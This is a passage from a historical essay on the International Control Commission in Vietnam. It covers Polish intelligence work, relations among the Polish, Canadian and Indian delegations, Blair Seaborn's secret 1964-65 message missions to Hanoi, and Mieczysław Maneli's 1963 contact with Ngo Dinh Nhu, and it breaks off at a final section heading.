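In 1954 the Canadians worried that Poland would use the commission for espionage in the South. Military intelligence seems to have become a large part of the Polish delegation's work only after American combat troops landed in March 1965. In a project summary for NCN, Poland's national science funder, Słowiak writes that more and more intelligence officers then came to Saigon to watch the American forces at close range. With few inspections left to do, the delegation's soldiers mainly collected information until the commission closed in 1973.

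Poland also had a military attaché in Hanoi, who belonged to the embassy, not the commission. He reported to the same military intelligence directorate that had placed officers in Korean ports. According to *Was America close to victory in Vietnam?* (Benken, 2023), an officer from the delegation visited Hanoi about once a month and told the attaché what was happening in the South. The delegation's officers also supplied material for a surprisingly respectful note on the South Vietnamese army, which described its ordinary soldiers as brave and obedient.

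The Polish attaché and the delegation's military team did not always reach the same conclusions. In June 1969 the attaché, Colonel Jan Kamela, wrote that the communist forces in the South had overestimated themselves during the Tet Offensive of 1968 and lost heavily in men, equipment and morale. The military team reported the same month that the fighting had eased for other reasons: small units were more effective, peace talks were under way in Paris, and the communists had strong reserves across the borders in Laos and Cambodia.

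Benken finds that recent English-language research supports the attaché. Being nearer to the Americans did not make the officers in Saigon better analysts. They also drew on ordinary sources, including the American forces' newspaper, Stars and Stripes, which people could read without a post on a truce commission.

The Paris agreement of January 1973 replaced the old commission with a new one, whose communist members were Poland and Hungary. Polish military intelligence set up a station in South Vietnam that year, code-named Palm, which worked with a Hungarian station and with North Vietnam, according to Gruszka (2019), a doctoral thesis on the service's part in the war. The Poles also had to watch their own people, and IPN's *Sprawozdania z pracy kontrwywiadowczej w Międzynarodowej Komisji Kontroli i Nadzoru*, a file in the archive of Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, holds 190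 pages of military counter-intelligence reports from this commission. One Polish radio operator, Zenon Celegrat, arrived in Saigon in June 1974 and fell in love with Nguyen Thi Tuoi, a dancer at the commission's club. His superiors moved him to Da Nang, but the affair went on. Gruszka (2023), in *Romans Nguyen Thi Tuoi z Zenonem Celegratem podczas jego pobytu w Wietnamie*, says that the South Vietnamese police told Tuoi to persuade him to work for American intelligence. In January 1975 she gave a party where a CIA officer met him, and the agency recruited him before he left Vietnam in March. He later passed it information from inside Poland.

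### Poles and Canadians

The Canadians arrived expecting personal insults and endless obstruction from the Poles, while Polish documents described the Canadians as representatives of American "agencies". Both delegations had decided that winning over the Indians was the way to succeed. The Polish instructions said that "the Indians should not be antagonized".

The first months surprised both the Poles and the Canadians. Ogrodziński reported an "idyll of unanimity" and found it "extremely interesting" that the Canadians showed no pro-American tendencies. He suspected that American agents among them were working in secret. Słowiak attributes the calm to Canada's early effort to be impartial and to the weakness of the Polish delegation, which had too few interpreters to argue much. The Canadians never noticed this weakness and could not understand why the Poles were so easy to work with.

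It did not last. More interpreters arrived, the dispute over people leaving the North grew worse, and by early 1955 Polish reports were describing Canadian arguments in military language, as assaults and fortifications. The officers still got on well, and Polish memoirs almost always describe the Canadians as pleasant and polite. Members of the two delegations watched films and drank together, lent each other a projector, and gave each other lifts to the doctor.

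This tolerance extended to intelligence. Each delegation knew the other was collecting it, but "we just did not talk about it", Seaborn told Virdee in 2003.

In Korea, similar activity had contributed to a crisis. One explanation for the difference is that both blocs gained something in Vietnam. Canadians could go to Hanoi and Poles could live in Saigon, so either delegation would have risked its own access by accusing the other. In Korea, the benefits had been so one-sided that the Americans had little to lose when the inspections stopped.

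The commission's weakness probably mattered more. In Korea, American commanders had wanted to get rid of the armistice's limits on new weapons as well as its inspectors. The Vietnamese ceasefire had similar limits, but the United States built up South Vietnam's forces anyway. Słowiak writes that by 1960 the Americans had stopped worrying about the commission. Polish intelligence officers began arriving in larger numbers five years later. By then there was hardly any arms control left for them to endanger, so Washington had much less reason to object to them.

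The delegations also wanted the commission to look important, so they tried to keep their quarrels private and settled many of them socially, which let them issue unanimous documents. But they extended this tolerance to the violations they were there to report. Polish officers claimed that they could not tell which country had made the weapons found in Viet Cong stores. Canadians in the demilitarised zone said that the jets flying north were too high for them to see any American markings.

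### India

North Vietnam was less relaxed about spying than the Canadians and Poles were. On 22 November 1963 Ha Van Lau, its liaison officer with the commission, told the Polish embassy that his leaders had lost patience. In *Secret Telegram from Chodorek (Hanoi) to Morski (Warsaw)*, Chodorek (1963) passed on the complaint that the commission had exceeded its role in several ways, including "spying by the Indians and Canadians". Hanoi blamed India most, saying that the Indian government was moving closer to the United States every day and that its delegation was carrying out American policy in Southeast Asia.

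Hanoi wanted to remove the inspection teams from both North and South, leaving only those in the demilitarised zone. The Korean commission had ended up in much the same position in 1956. Hanoi planned to tell Britain and the Soviet Union, which had chaired the Geneva conference, that the commission had organisational and financial difficulties, without mentioning spying or politics. Unlike South Korea, Hanoi did not want the whole commission gone. It wanted to restrict the Indians and Canadians, and still had a use for the Polish delegation.

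Chodorek's telegram gives no example of Indian spying. The political charge had more support. India fought a border war with China in 1962, the same year it joined Canada in a report against the North. Gnoinska notes that India did not want Vietnam to fall under Chinese influence, and India agreed with Washington on this.

But the Polish cables do not show the chairman taking American orders. Ramchundur Goburdhun, the chairman in 1963, told Maneli in March that Diem had promised to get rid of the Americans himself and follow India's policy of non-alignment if the North and the guerrillas gave him some respite. Goburdhun wanted Maneli to put this to Hanoi. That month Ogrodziński, now Poland's ambassador in New Delhi, reported that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, would really have liked to withdraw from Vietnam and leave China and the United States to face each other.

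Goburdhun was much closer to Diem's family than to the Americans. Maneli noted that Nhu's wife had just spent four hours at Goburdhun's villa. Goburdhun believed that any other government in Saigon would be worse. By the autumn, however, Washington was prepared to let South Vietnam's generals overthrow Diem, and they did so three weeks before Hanoi made its complaint. Goburdhun's scheme may have been naive, and Hanoi had reason enough to distrust him because it would have helped Diem survive, but he meant it to get American forces out of the country.

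The Polish documents show an Indian commissioner telling a communist colleague what he had learned from South Vietnam's president, in the hope that it would reach Hanoi. They do not show whether Indian officials also gave commission reports to Washington or London, and finding out would require a search of American, British and Indian files. The Canadians, at least, did not treat India as one of their own side. Lett wrote early in the commission's work that he could predict most Polish moves quite easily, and that the Indian attitude worried him more.

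## How did Blair Seaborn carry messages between Washington and Hanoi?

In the spring of 1964 President Johnson's advisers were planning possible bombing raids on North Vietnam and wanted to warn its leaders privately first. They had no diplomats in Hanoi, so they chose Blair Seaborn, whom Canada was about to send to Saigon as its commissioner. Seaborn went to Hanoi six times between June 1964 and October 1965, in an operation code-named Bacon.

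The American and Canadian governments both later compiled secret histories of these contacts. The American one, *Settlement of the Conflict*, is part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's study of the war, and contains a short analysis followed by extracts from cables. The Canadian one is part of a 1973 study by the diplomat William Thomas Delworth. He seems to have worked on the operation, since he recalls what "we" in Ottawa felt at the time. Canada's national archives released it after an access request, according to the University of Toronto's *Introduction* to the online edition.

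### The arrangement of spring 1964

Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador in Saigon, first proposed the mission, according to McKee, High and Dunn's annotated transcript of a White House telephone call, *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*. Canada was an obvious choice because its delegation could visit Hanoi and already shared its reports with Washington.

Seaborn had just returned from the embassy in Moscow, where he had helped pass Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, along to British and American intelligence, according to the historian Donaghy (2019) in *Blair Seaborn Obituary*. Donaghy suggests that this may have brought Seaborn to Washington's attention.

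Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, flew to Ottawa on 30 April to see Lester Pearson, by then prime minister, and Paul Martin, the foreign minister. The Canadians agreed that Seaborn would spend much more time in Hanoi than earlier commissioners had and try to get close to its senior leaders, starting with President Ho Chi Minh.

In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam* of 1 May 1964, Rusk first asked whether Ho felt overextended or trusted China to back him fully, and whether Ho was driving the war himself or giving in to pro-Chinese colleagues. Rusk also wanted Seaborn to tell Hanoi that the United States was determined to see the war through, that it wanted no bases in South Vietnam or Laos, and that peace could bring trade and food.

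In the same conversation, Pearson also agreed to have the Canadian delegation try harder to separate the Poles from North Vietnam, though he doubted it would do much good. This request concerned how Canada would act inside the commission, not delivering messages.

Lodge wanted something harsher. On 15 May he suggested that South Vietnamese aircraft bomb a target in the North as a prelude to Seaborn's arrival, if there was a large enough terrorist attack in the South first. He also wanted the Canadians to tell Hanoi that it would be "punished". The State Department replied that such a specific message might lead the Canadians to ask what the Americans really planned. Lodge answered that it did not matter whether the Canadians agreed, as long as Seaborn delivered the message and accurately reported what he heard.

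The plans were not settled. On 27 May Johnson told McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, that he had lain awake worrying about another Korea, and asked what Vietnam was worth to him. Bundy thought the messages Seaborn was willing to carry might help a great deal in ending the trouble peacefully. Later in the call he said that a president could make a threat without having decided to carry it out, as he believed Kennedy had done at least once. Bundy was talking about Vietnam policy in general, but Seaborn's first message was a threat of this kind.

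The next day Johnson and Bundy met Pearson in New York. Pearson had great reservations about nuclear weapons, but said that careful attacks on selected targets with "iron bombs" would be "a different thing". He said he would personally understand such attacks if the messages through Seaborn achieved nothing. In Ottawa William Sullivan, Rusk's special assistant for Vietnam, briefed Seaborn and found Martin a little nervous about a wider war. The written terms required Seaborn and his government only to transmit messages faithfully in each direction, not to agree with them.

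The State Department normally drafted a message and gave it to the Canadian embassy in Washington, which telegraphed it to Ottawa. Officials there wanted time to study it before they allowed delivery. Seaborn then delivered it orally in Hanoi. He reported to Ottawa, which gave his telegrams to the Americans, and he usually briefed the American embassy in Saigon himself. Hanoi could have answered by the same route, but it never sent a formal message.

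Ottawa also had to time Seaborn's trips carefully. If he went north more often than previous commissioners, the South might become suspicious and the North might think the Americans were too eager. If he made a routine trip a few days before Washington had an urgent message, he would have no good reason to go back.

### Two meetings with Pham Van Dong

Seaborn left for Saigon with his instructions strapped to his body, then flew on to Hanoi in an Air France Stratoliner. On 18 June, Prime Minister Pham Van Dong received him for an hour and a half. Seaborn first showed him a letter of instructions from Pearson, which Dong read twice.

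Then Seaborn gave the American message in French. He said that Johnson was a man of peace but would not let Southeast Asia fall to communist subversion. The United States held Hanoi responsible for the guerrilla war and saw the war as a test for similar ones elsewhere. It had no wish to overthrow the government in Hanoi, and communist countries such as Poland and Yugoslavia had benefited from keeping to their own territory. But American patience was growing thin. Under his outline, Seaborn could also compare the two sides' military strength if he thought it would be "educational". He skipped that, but said that the North would suffer the greatest devastation if the war spread.

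Pham Van Dong listened without interrupting. He had no specific message to send back, but he described what Hanoi would call a just solution. American forces would leave, and South Vietnam would become neutral, as Cambodia was. The National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement fighting in the South, would help decide its future, and the country would eventually reunite by negotiation. He said he was in no hurry. Seaborn asked whether he realised that American commitments in Vietnam had implications far beyond the region. Pham Van Dong laughed and said he did, but that the stakes were just as high for the Front. He promised that the North would not provoke the United States. He also said Seaborn would certainly meet Ho Chi Minh next time, but that meeting never took place.

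Four days later Seaborn answered Washington's questions about the leadership. He warned that he had spent only three days in the North and had no earlier experience of Asia. No Vietnamese he spoke to had referred to China or the Soviet Union by name, and a guide at an exhibition on economic progress had talked for half an hour without mentioning foreign aid. He had found no evidence of war weariness or of a split between soldiers and politicians. His answers also drew on officers from the commission's inspection teams, who told him that consumer goods were still scarce but much easier to find than a year earlier.

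Seaborn concluded that it would be unwise to count on exhaustion, factional quarrels or offers of aid to make Hanoi seek a deal. He thought its leaders were completely convinced that no level of military action would bring the Americans success. He was less sure that they believed the United States would really bomb them.

North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August, before Seaborn's second visit. The United States reported another attack on 4 August, which almost certainly never happened, and bombed North Vietnamese naval targets the next day. In the message it gave Seaborn to deliver, Washington denied that American destroyers had taken any part in raids on North Vietnamese islands and said it could not understand the North's motives. It mentioned the extra aircraft going to South Vietnam and Thailand and the near-unanimous support of Congress,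 and warned that Hanoi could expect "to continue to suffer the consequences" if it did not change course.

Rusk reconsidered that phrase and sent a flash telegram the next morning to delete "to continue". Seaborn's instructions, presumably from Ottawa, also left out the last two points. The first was that Hanoi knew what it had to do to restore peace. The second was that the United States had ways of measuring Hanoi's part in the war and would watch how Hanoi responded to what Seaborn was saying.

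Pham Van Dong met Seaborn on 13 August with two other officials present and was very angry. He said the Americans were carrying the war to the North because they could find no way out in the South, and that Johnson was trying to outbid his Republican opponent in the coming election. He also said that if war came to North Vietnam, it would come to the whole of Southeast Asia. But he calmed down as he talked and said he wanted the channel to stay open, however unpleasant the messages.

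Seaborn found this mildly encouraging. He did not expect Hanoi to use the channel for proposals any time soon, because he thought Pham Van Dong believed he was winning and had no need to compromise. The American warning had angered Pham Van Dong but did not seem to worry him. The city, however, was preparing for more raids with air-raid drills, slit trenches and brick bunkers.

### From the prime minister to the liaison officers

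Before the third visit, Seaborn told the Americans he hoped any new message would be much more specific, whether an offer or a warning. The text he received on 3 December contained neither an offer nor a warning. He was to express personal concern about a possible direct confrontation between South and North, and say that the time seemed ripe for any message Hanoi wished to send. Yet when the Canadian ambassador asked whether Seaborn could imply that Washington would like to hear proposals, the State Department emphatically said no.

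Officials in Ottawa were disappointed and angry, Delworth recalls in the part of his study that the University of Toronto published as *Seaborn Third Mission*. They were also beginning to suspect that the Americans were not telling them everything. They sent Seaborn anyway, because the situation looked ominous and refusing seemed riskier.

Apart from exchanging pleasantries with Pham Van Dong at the theatre, Seaborn talked to only one North Vietnamese official in Hanoi, Colonel Ha Van Lau of the army's liaison mission, who barely responded. At Washington's request, Seaborn had not sought appointments with senior leaders, so their silence did not necessarily mean they were refusing to see him. He also told foreign diplomats in the city not to rule out American air strikes. He reported that the tension of August had gone and that nobody seemed to expect anything dramatic soon. Rusk's special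 assistant for Vietnam said it was useful even to know that the North Vietnamese had nothing to say.

Months later the Canadians learned about another possible contact. According to a magazine article by Eric Sevareid, the UN secretary-general, U Thant, had persuaded Hanoi in the autumn of 1964 to send someone to meet an American in Rangoon. Washington postponed the meeting until after the presidential election, and then Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed it. Delworth wonders whether the Americans kept the December visit so passive to see if Hanoi would mention Rangoon to Seaborn, but he had no document to support this.

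In February 1965 the United States resumed bombing the North. Ottawa now took the initiative and asked whether Washington had a message for Seaborn to deliver. Washington sent a statement that the American ambassador in Warsaw had already read to Chinese diplomats. In it, the United States said it would keep helping the South as long as the North supported attacks there, and would be satisfied if all parties observed the Geneva agreements.

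Pearson was unenthusiastic but felt he could not flatly refuse. He let Seaborn decide on the spot whether to deliver the statement. He also told Seaborn to stay close to the Warsaw wording, because the Chinese might have passed on a harsher version and any difference could confuse Hanoi.

Seaborn arrived on 1 March and asked to see the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who was "too busy". On 4 March he slowly read a French translation of the message to Ha Van Lau, who thought it contained nothing new and said the Chinese had already reported it. During the same period the prime minister received a man named Stawicki, probably the departing Polish commissioner, for a farewell call. Seaborn concluded that Hanoi had very little interest in using him. He gathered that its leaders were not seriously worried by the bombing, because they saw it as an attempt to gain a better position at a conference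 that the Americans badly wanted.

The State Department was more satisfied, because Hanoi had heard its position and the channel was still open. In the University of Toronto's *Seaborn Fourth Mission*, Delworth summarized the result in Hanoi as "zero".

### The argument over the fifth visit

On 7 April Johnson offered unconditional negotiations. The next day Pham Van Dong published four points as the basis for a settlement, one of which was American withdrawal. The United States stopped bombing from 12 to 18 May. The obvious question by then was whether Hanoi regarded the Four Points as conditions for starting talks or as aims to pursue in them.

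Under the American draft, Seaborn was to express regret that Hanoi had not responded to the bombing pause and say that Washington would still consider "reciprocal actions on each side". He could ask about the Four Points only if the North Vietnamese raised them first, and then as a matter of personal interest.

Ottawa wanted Seaborn to ask on Canada's behalf. Delworth writes in the University of Toronto's *Seaborn Fifth Mission* that no minister could have told Parliament he had sent someone to Hanoi without instructions to seek clarification. The American embassy in Saigon learned of the Canadian instructions and asked Seaborn to wait for confirmation. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam* of May 1965, the Canadian embassy in Washington then confirmed on 30 May that new orders would bring the mission "back into line". Ottawa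 complained to Seaborn that such caution might already have destroyed the channel. Canada had begun by offering to carry American messages without endorsing them, and within a year it was changing its own questions because the Americans objected.

Pearson bet one piastre that nobody in Hanoi would talk to Seaborn, but Seaborn saw Ha Van Lau on 1 June and the new foreign minister, Nguyen Duy Trinh, on 3 June. Seaborn stressed Canada's own interest before delivering the American message, and pressed Trinh on what the Four Points were. Trinh stayed vague and said the American offer of discussions was deceitful while the bombing and troop build-up continued. Seaborn thought the leaders seemed, if anything, more confident than in March and determined to go on almost regardless of the damage.

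The Americans had another source on this question. On 18 May Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris, had told the French foreign ministry that the Four Points were the "best" basis for a settlement, and that American withdrawal could come at the end of a negotiation. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the State Department's head of Far Eastern affairs, mentioned the approach briefly to the Canadian ambassador on 28 May. He gave a full account only on 7 June, after Seaborn had returned, and explained that Washington had wanted to see whether a new channel was opening.

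Pearson wrote that the Americans should have told Canada what Bo had said before sending Seaborn. He had a point, because Seaborn could then have asked Trinh directly about the timing of a withdrawal. Asking might have made no difference, since Trinh was not inclined to explain anything.

By then the secret was coming out. On 7 June Martin told the House of Commons that Seaborn had been to Hanoi, presenting the visit as a Canadian initiative. Three days later he told a committee that he believed the Four Points were preconditions, which was more than Seaborn had reported. At a press conference on 17 June, Johnson quoted from Seaborn's report to prove that Hanoi did not want to negotiate. When Seaborn heard, he said Johnson had "blown my cover."

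On 10 June, Seaborn had already advised Ottawa to discourage the Americans from using the channel again. He thought it was producing only more hostility towards the United States and annoyance with Canada, and that repeated messages might make Hanoi think the Americans were looking for a way out. Ottawa was also worried about his safety in Saigon, where some in the government might object to a diplomat who seemed to be arranging talks with the enemy.

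Seaborn made one more trip, from 30 September to 5 October 1965, for an ordinary commission meeting. The Canadians had told Washington that they would consider only something new and substantial, and the Americans sent no message. The most senior person he saw was Ha Van Lau's deputy, Colonel Mai Lam, who delivered "the usual diatribe", according to the University of Toronto's *Seaborn Final Mission and the End of Bacon*.

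### Two governments' accounts

The Pentagon analysis *Settlement of the Conflict* describes Seaborn's messages as "unusually substantive and dramatic", while Delworth found the later ones almost empty. Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to different visits. The Pentagon analysis relies mainly on the visits of June and August 1964, when the prime minister was answering American warnings at length. Delworth's complaints are about the visits from December onwards.

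Their explanations for the failure also differ. The Pentagon analysts blamed incompatible beliefs about the war, since Washington thought military pressure would work and Hanoi did not. Delworth put more weight on how the Americans used the channel and on the publicity. The Pentagon explanation is more fundamental, because Pham Van Dong already had no wish to compromise in August 1964, before the empty messages and the press stories. But Delworth's account better explains why the Canadians gave up.

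The American volume leaves out most of the Canadian side. It says that Seaborn delivered the Warsaw text in March 1965 at American request, but does not mention that Ottawa had first asked for a message. It includes the American drafts for May 1965 but not Ottawa's rejected version, and it stops in June, so it omits the October visit. Donaghy writes that Seaborn made six trips with messages from Washington, but Delworth makes clear that he carried none on the last.

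It also contains some plain mistakes. The analysis dates the bombing pause and the fifth visit to 1964 instead of 1965. One summary says Seaborn and Pham Van Dong were alone on 18 June, but Seaborn's telegram, reprinted a few pages later, says Mai Lam was there too. The telegrams are therefore more reliable than the summaries.

Delworth's study has the opposite weakness. Parts of it depend on one participant's memory eight years later, because it records reasoning that officials "never committed to paper", including some of their doubts about the December visit. Delworth also wrote it after critics had spent years accusing Canada of complicity in the war, and he plainly wanted to answer them.

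### Contact, threat or intelligence?

Seaborn himself was never certain whether the first message was meant to start peace talks or to prepare the ground for escalation.

There is good evidence for the threat. Lodge wrote in May 1964 that if American attacks on the North ever became open, a record of having given Ho "fair warning" would put the United States in a strong moral position with Congress, the public and the UN. On 1 June, Joseph Mendenhall of the State Department outlined a much tougher message than the one Seaborn carried. It gave Hanoi one week to stop all fighting in the South, after which American air and naval attacks would begin.

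Mendenhall wrote his draft on the assumption that Washington had decided to attack, which it had not. He advised against giving it to the Canadians before Seaborn had sounded out Hanoi for the first time, and the records contain no sign that Seaborn ever received it. Seaborn's June message was a threat but not an ultimatum, since it set no deadline and did not say what the United States would do. The American bombing in August followed the clashes at sea, and sustained bombing began months later.

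The assurances about bases and the survival of the Hanoi government, along with the hints of economic help, support the view that the missions were a sincere attempt at contact. But the most generous offer was also in Mendenhall's unsent draft, which would have offered Hanoi food aid, trade, diplomatic recognition and, within a year, the withdrawal of all but 350 American military personnel if it stopped the war. Seaborn could offer only a vague reference to Poland and Yugoslavia. P. R. Kreisberg, who reviewed the contacts for the State Department in November 1965, noted that neither the Americans in their message nor Pham Van Dong in his June reply had raised direct talks.

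Kreisberg still thought the tone of that meeting gave some reason to expect progress at the next one. Pham Van Dong had said that neutrality for the South need not be just a first step towards reunification, a point a negotiator would have wanted to explore. The Americans never asked Seaborn to return to it. The August message was about the Gulf of Tonkin, and the next two contained nothing new. Hanoi did not pursue the matter either. By May 1965 Washington was openly offering to negotiate, but it still told Seaborn not to raise the most important question.

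Seaborn's job included gathering intelligence from the start. Rusk's list began with Ho's state of mind. Under the June instructions, he was to look for war weariness, factions, disagreements between politicians and soldiers, and signs of Chinese influence. The December message was explicitly a probe. Delworth writes in the University of Toronto's *First Ronning Mission*, which deals with a later Canadian emissary, that Seaborn's trip in May and June 1965 was partly meant to find out how Hanoi had reacted to the bombing pause.

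Seaborn's reports were good, though cautious and mostly negative. He said in June 1964 that Hanoi was neither exhausted nor divided enough to seek a deal, and he saw no reason to change his mind over the following year. If the main purpose was to find out whether threats would work, his reports gave Washington an early answer, which it did not act on.

Donaghy argues that the later messages were clearly designed to justify a larger American combat role, but the cables about the December and March messages suggest that American officials mostly wanted to see if Hanoi had anything to say while offering as little as possible. Johnson certainly used the June 1965 report to justify that role, and that November the State Department, under pressure over Rangoon, asked to make more details public. Ottawa agreed only on condition that nobody revealed that Seaborn had carried American messages. These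 later uses do not show that officials planned the messages to justify a larger war.

The first two messages are best described as warnings with a small inducement attached. Seaborn, who delivered them, was also supposed to assess the people he was warning. The later messages were mostly probes. The Canadians also wanted to help start negotiations. *The Eternal Diplomat and the Reluctant Warrior* (Ratcliffe, 2009), a thesis based on Canadian and American archives, argues that Ottawa sought a diplomatic role partly to restrain American policy and partly to satisfy its ally without sending troops. Canada could therefore have sincerely wanted contact even when Washington had little interest in it.

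### Commissioner and messenger

Seaborn's seat on the commission let him visit Hanoi without having to explain why. He could go even when he had no message to carry, and either government could leave a visit unused without publicly ending the exchange. The messages also gave Canada a reason to stay on the commission. When Seaborn recommended moves towards withdrawal in September 1964, Martin refused, partly because he wanted to keep open one of the few Western channels to Hanoi.

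The instructions that came with this refusal told Seaborn to take every opportunity to make the commission record communist violations. He was to "mute but not disregard" the expected pressure to record American and South Vietnamese violations too, on the grounds that those were already well known. The difficulty was that North Vietnam was being asked to trust an intermediary whose government had told him to build a case against it.

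The arrangement also gave Canada information that a truce supervisor should probably not have had. In December 1964 William Bundy told the Canadian ambassador about planned American bombing in Laos and possible reprisals against the southern part of North Vietnam. Ottawa asked the Americans to postpone the Laos raids because Seaborn would be in Hanoi with the other two commissioners, but this proved impossible. The Canadians therefore knew about possible attacks on the North that they might later have to judge as commission members. Pearson had already told Johnson he would understand such attacks if the messages failed.

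When the bombing came before the commission in February 1965, the Canadians attached their minority statement about Northern subversion. Delworth insists that they did not coordinate it with Washington, and nothing in either government's account contradicts him. They might well have written the same statement even if Seaborn had never carried a message, but Pearson's private assurance would have made it hard to convince Hanoi of that.

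Hanoi connected Seaborn's work as a messenger with his role as a commissioner. Mai Lam, who sat in on his first meeting with Pham Van Dong, was deputy head of the mission that dealt with the commission. When Hanoi's leaders lost interest in the messages, they left Seaborn to the same mission. At the end of the June 1964 meeting, Pham Van Dong said he was very glad to have Seaborn there as a commissioner, but advised him not to put too many items on the commission's agenda or give himself too much work. This was close to what Hanoi had agreed with the Poles the year before. After the August bombing, Pham Van Dong wanted the commission to play "a more and more important role", presumably because it could now criticise the Americans.

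There is little sign, however, that Hanoi made one role depend on the other. Pham Van Dong never offered concessions through Seaborn in return for a quiet commission. He declined to see Seaborn three weeks after the minority statement, but the bombing explains this at least as well, and the foreign minister received Seaborn that June even though Canada had not withdrawn any of the statement. Ratcliffe notes that Hanoi had also expelled the commission's fixed inspection teams in February 1965. It had wanted to get rid of them since at least 1963, and it could do so without refusing to see the Canadian commissioner.

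## What happened when Polish commissioners carried messages?

Polish commissioners could carry messages as Seaborn did, but they were aligned with North Vietnam. They lived in Saigon among American diplomats and visited Hanoi as fellow communists. In 1963 Mieczysław Maneli disobeyed his instructions and used this position to meet the South Vietnamese president's brother. In 1966 Janusz Lewandowski, with his foreign minister's permission, nearly arranged a meeting between the American and North Vietnamese ambassadors in Warsaw.

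### An improvised answer in New Delhi

Poland had been looking for an opening before Maneli took up his post. In January 1963 its foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, visited New Delhi with a senior official, Jerzy Michałowski, and spoke to John Kenneth Galbraith, the American ambassador there. Gnoinska prints both sides' accounts, which disagree about who proposed what.

Galbraith wrote that the Poles suggested a more liberal government in the South, and that Ho Chi Minh would call off the insurrection in return. Galbraith had no instructions, so he improvised, asking why the communists should not stop fighting for six months, after which the Americans could withdraw. Michałowski remembered a six-month truce as Galbraith's idea. By February, a Soviet memorandum described an American plan, based on President Kennedy's opinion, to escape from a military and political dead end.

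Moscow liked the plan. Hanoi thought it was too early for a conference but asked the Poles to keep sounding out the Americans. Kennedy also wanted Galbraith to pursue the subject, but Galbraith said Rapacki had left India before the order arrived. Gnoinska found no evidence that anyone raised it with Galbraith again, and Warsaw became more cautious.

### Maneli's talk with Ngo Dinh Nhu

Almost everyone except Warsaw encouraged Maneli to mediate. In March Pham Van Dong, North Vietnam's prime minister, told him that the Poles would surely find "some intelligent formula" to let the Americans leave without losing face. In May the foreign minister, Xuan Thuy, asked him to tell "those interested in the South" that Hanoi wanted cultural exchanges and a rice-for-coal trade before any political settlement. Maneli reported that the Chinese ambassador in Hanoi was particularly keen on more political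 soundings. In Saigon the French ambassador, Roger Lalouette, saw him often and hoped to use him to bring North and South together.

But Warsaw's instructions of 4 June still stood: "Do not take up any mediating roles."

On 25 August Maneli met Ngo Dinh Nhu, President Diem's brother and closest adviser, at a reception. Nhu was conspicuously friendly and invited him for a talk. Maneli waited five days to telegraph Warsaw about the invitation, and did not mark the telegram urgent. He added that the Soviet ambassador in Hanoi, Suren Tovmassian, recommended that he go. The telegram reached Warsaw on 1 September, and clerks deciphered it on the evening of the 2nd, a few hours after Maneli and Nhu had their talk.

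Maneli later told the ministry that he had taken its silence for consent. This is a weak excuse, since he had given the ministry almost no time to answer. Gnoinska wonders whether he deliberately sent the news on a Friday. He may have been careless, but he had good reason to expect a refusal.

The conversation lasted almost two hours, and Nhu did most of the talking. According to Maneli's telegram of 4 September, Nhu said that he and Diem were studying Ho Chi Minh's proposal for a ceasefire and that something would happen within three months. He said he could not welcome the proposal openly because that would give the Americans an excuse to overthrow the government. He also said he was preparing for trade with the North and wanted a neutral Vietnam without foreign troops. Maneli concluded that Nhu wanted a contact that committed him to nothing, and that he still hoped to save his relations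 with Washington. Maneli did not mention any message for Hanoi in the telegram.

Nhu told it differently. That afternoon he assured the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, that when Maneli asked what he could report to Pham Van Dong, Nhu had answered "Nothing". On 6 September he told the CIA that Maneli had claimed to have Pham Van Dong's authority to mediate, suggested trading rice and beer for coal, and offered to help Nhu at any hour. Ten days later he told his generals that Maneli had brought a proposal from Pham Van Dong himself. On 18 September the American columnist Joseph Alsop published a version in which Hanoi, in its message, had "begged" Nhu to negotiate.

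Gnoinska thinks Nhu exaggerated to frighten the Americans into supporting him, and the way the offer grew from one telling to the next supports this. But he did not invent everything. Rice for coal was what Xuan Thuy had asked Maneli to mention, so Nhu had probably heard it from Maneli or from someone close to Maneli, such as Lalouette. A CIA source also said on 30 August, before the private meeting, that Maneli had asked him several times to tell Nhu that Maneli could carry messages to Pham Van Dong. The Polish files do not support this, but Maneli is unlikely to have reported an offer that his ministry had forbidden.

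### Warsaw, Hanoi and Moscow react

Alsop's column infuriated Warsaw. On 21 September the ministry ordered Maneli to explain what had happened and publish a denial. He invited two American reporters, David Halberstam and Neil Sheehan, to dinner and asked them to print a denial. Neither did, but the French embassy's bulletin and Le Monde printed it. On 27 September Warsaw reprimanded him for getting involved in a "Paris-Washington-Saigon game".

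Hanoi was pleased and asked him to accept if Nhu invited him again. Maneli refused, as Warsaw required.

Moscow's view is less clear. Tovmassian had encouraged the visit, but he may have been speaking for himself. Gnoinska concludes that the Soviet government wanted to stay out of the intrigues in Saigon. She infers this largely from Moscow's poor relations with Hanoi and from Poland's caution. None of the documents she publishes records a Soviet reaction to the meeting. The Russian historian Ilya Gaiduk thought Moscow might have tacitly approved.

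The rumours did damage in Washington. On 13 September Lodge asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to consider what to do if Nhu told the Americans to leave. Robert Miller, who served in the embassy, later called Nhu's possible approaches to Hanoi "an important secondary factor" in the decision not to obstruct the generals' coup. The generals killed Diem and Nhu in November. Their government then used the story of Polish mediation to justify itself and threatened Poland's place on the commission.

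### What Maneli wrote later

Maneli lost his university post in 1968 and moved to the United States. In his memoir, *War of the Vanquished* (1971), he denied having been a mediator. His account there of what Nhu said broadly matches his telegrams, but he is less reliable about whether he had permission. He wrote that he had cabled Warsaw about the appointment and received no answer, without mentioning how late he had sent the news.

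Maneli also quoted a cable from Warsaw telling him to ignore the invitation. He said the cable arrived after the visit. Gnoinska could not find it and raises the possibility that it never existed. But in his telegram of 5 September, Maneli answers a Warsaw cable numbered 10016 and defends himself for having gone, so the ministry had evidently objected by then, whatever its exact words.

In 1975 Maneli wrote in the New York Times that Diem and Nhu had secretly asked him in the spring of 1963, through Lalouette, to explore peace with Hanoi. The article did not mention the September meeting. The Polish telegrams mention no such request, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the denials in his memoir. The telegrams are better evidence, although he wrote them for superiors who had told him not to mediate.

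### Lewandowski and Lodge

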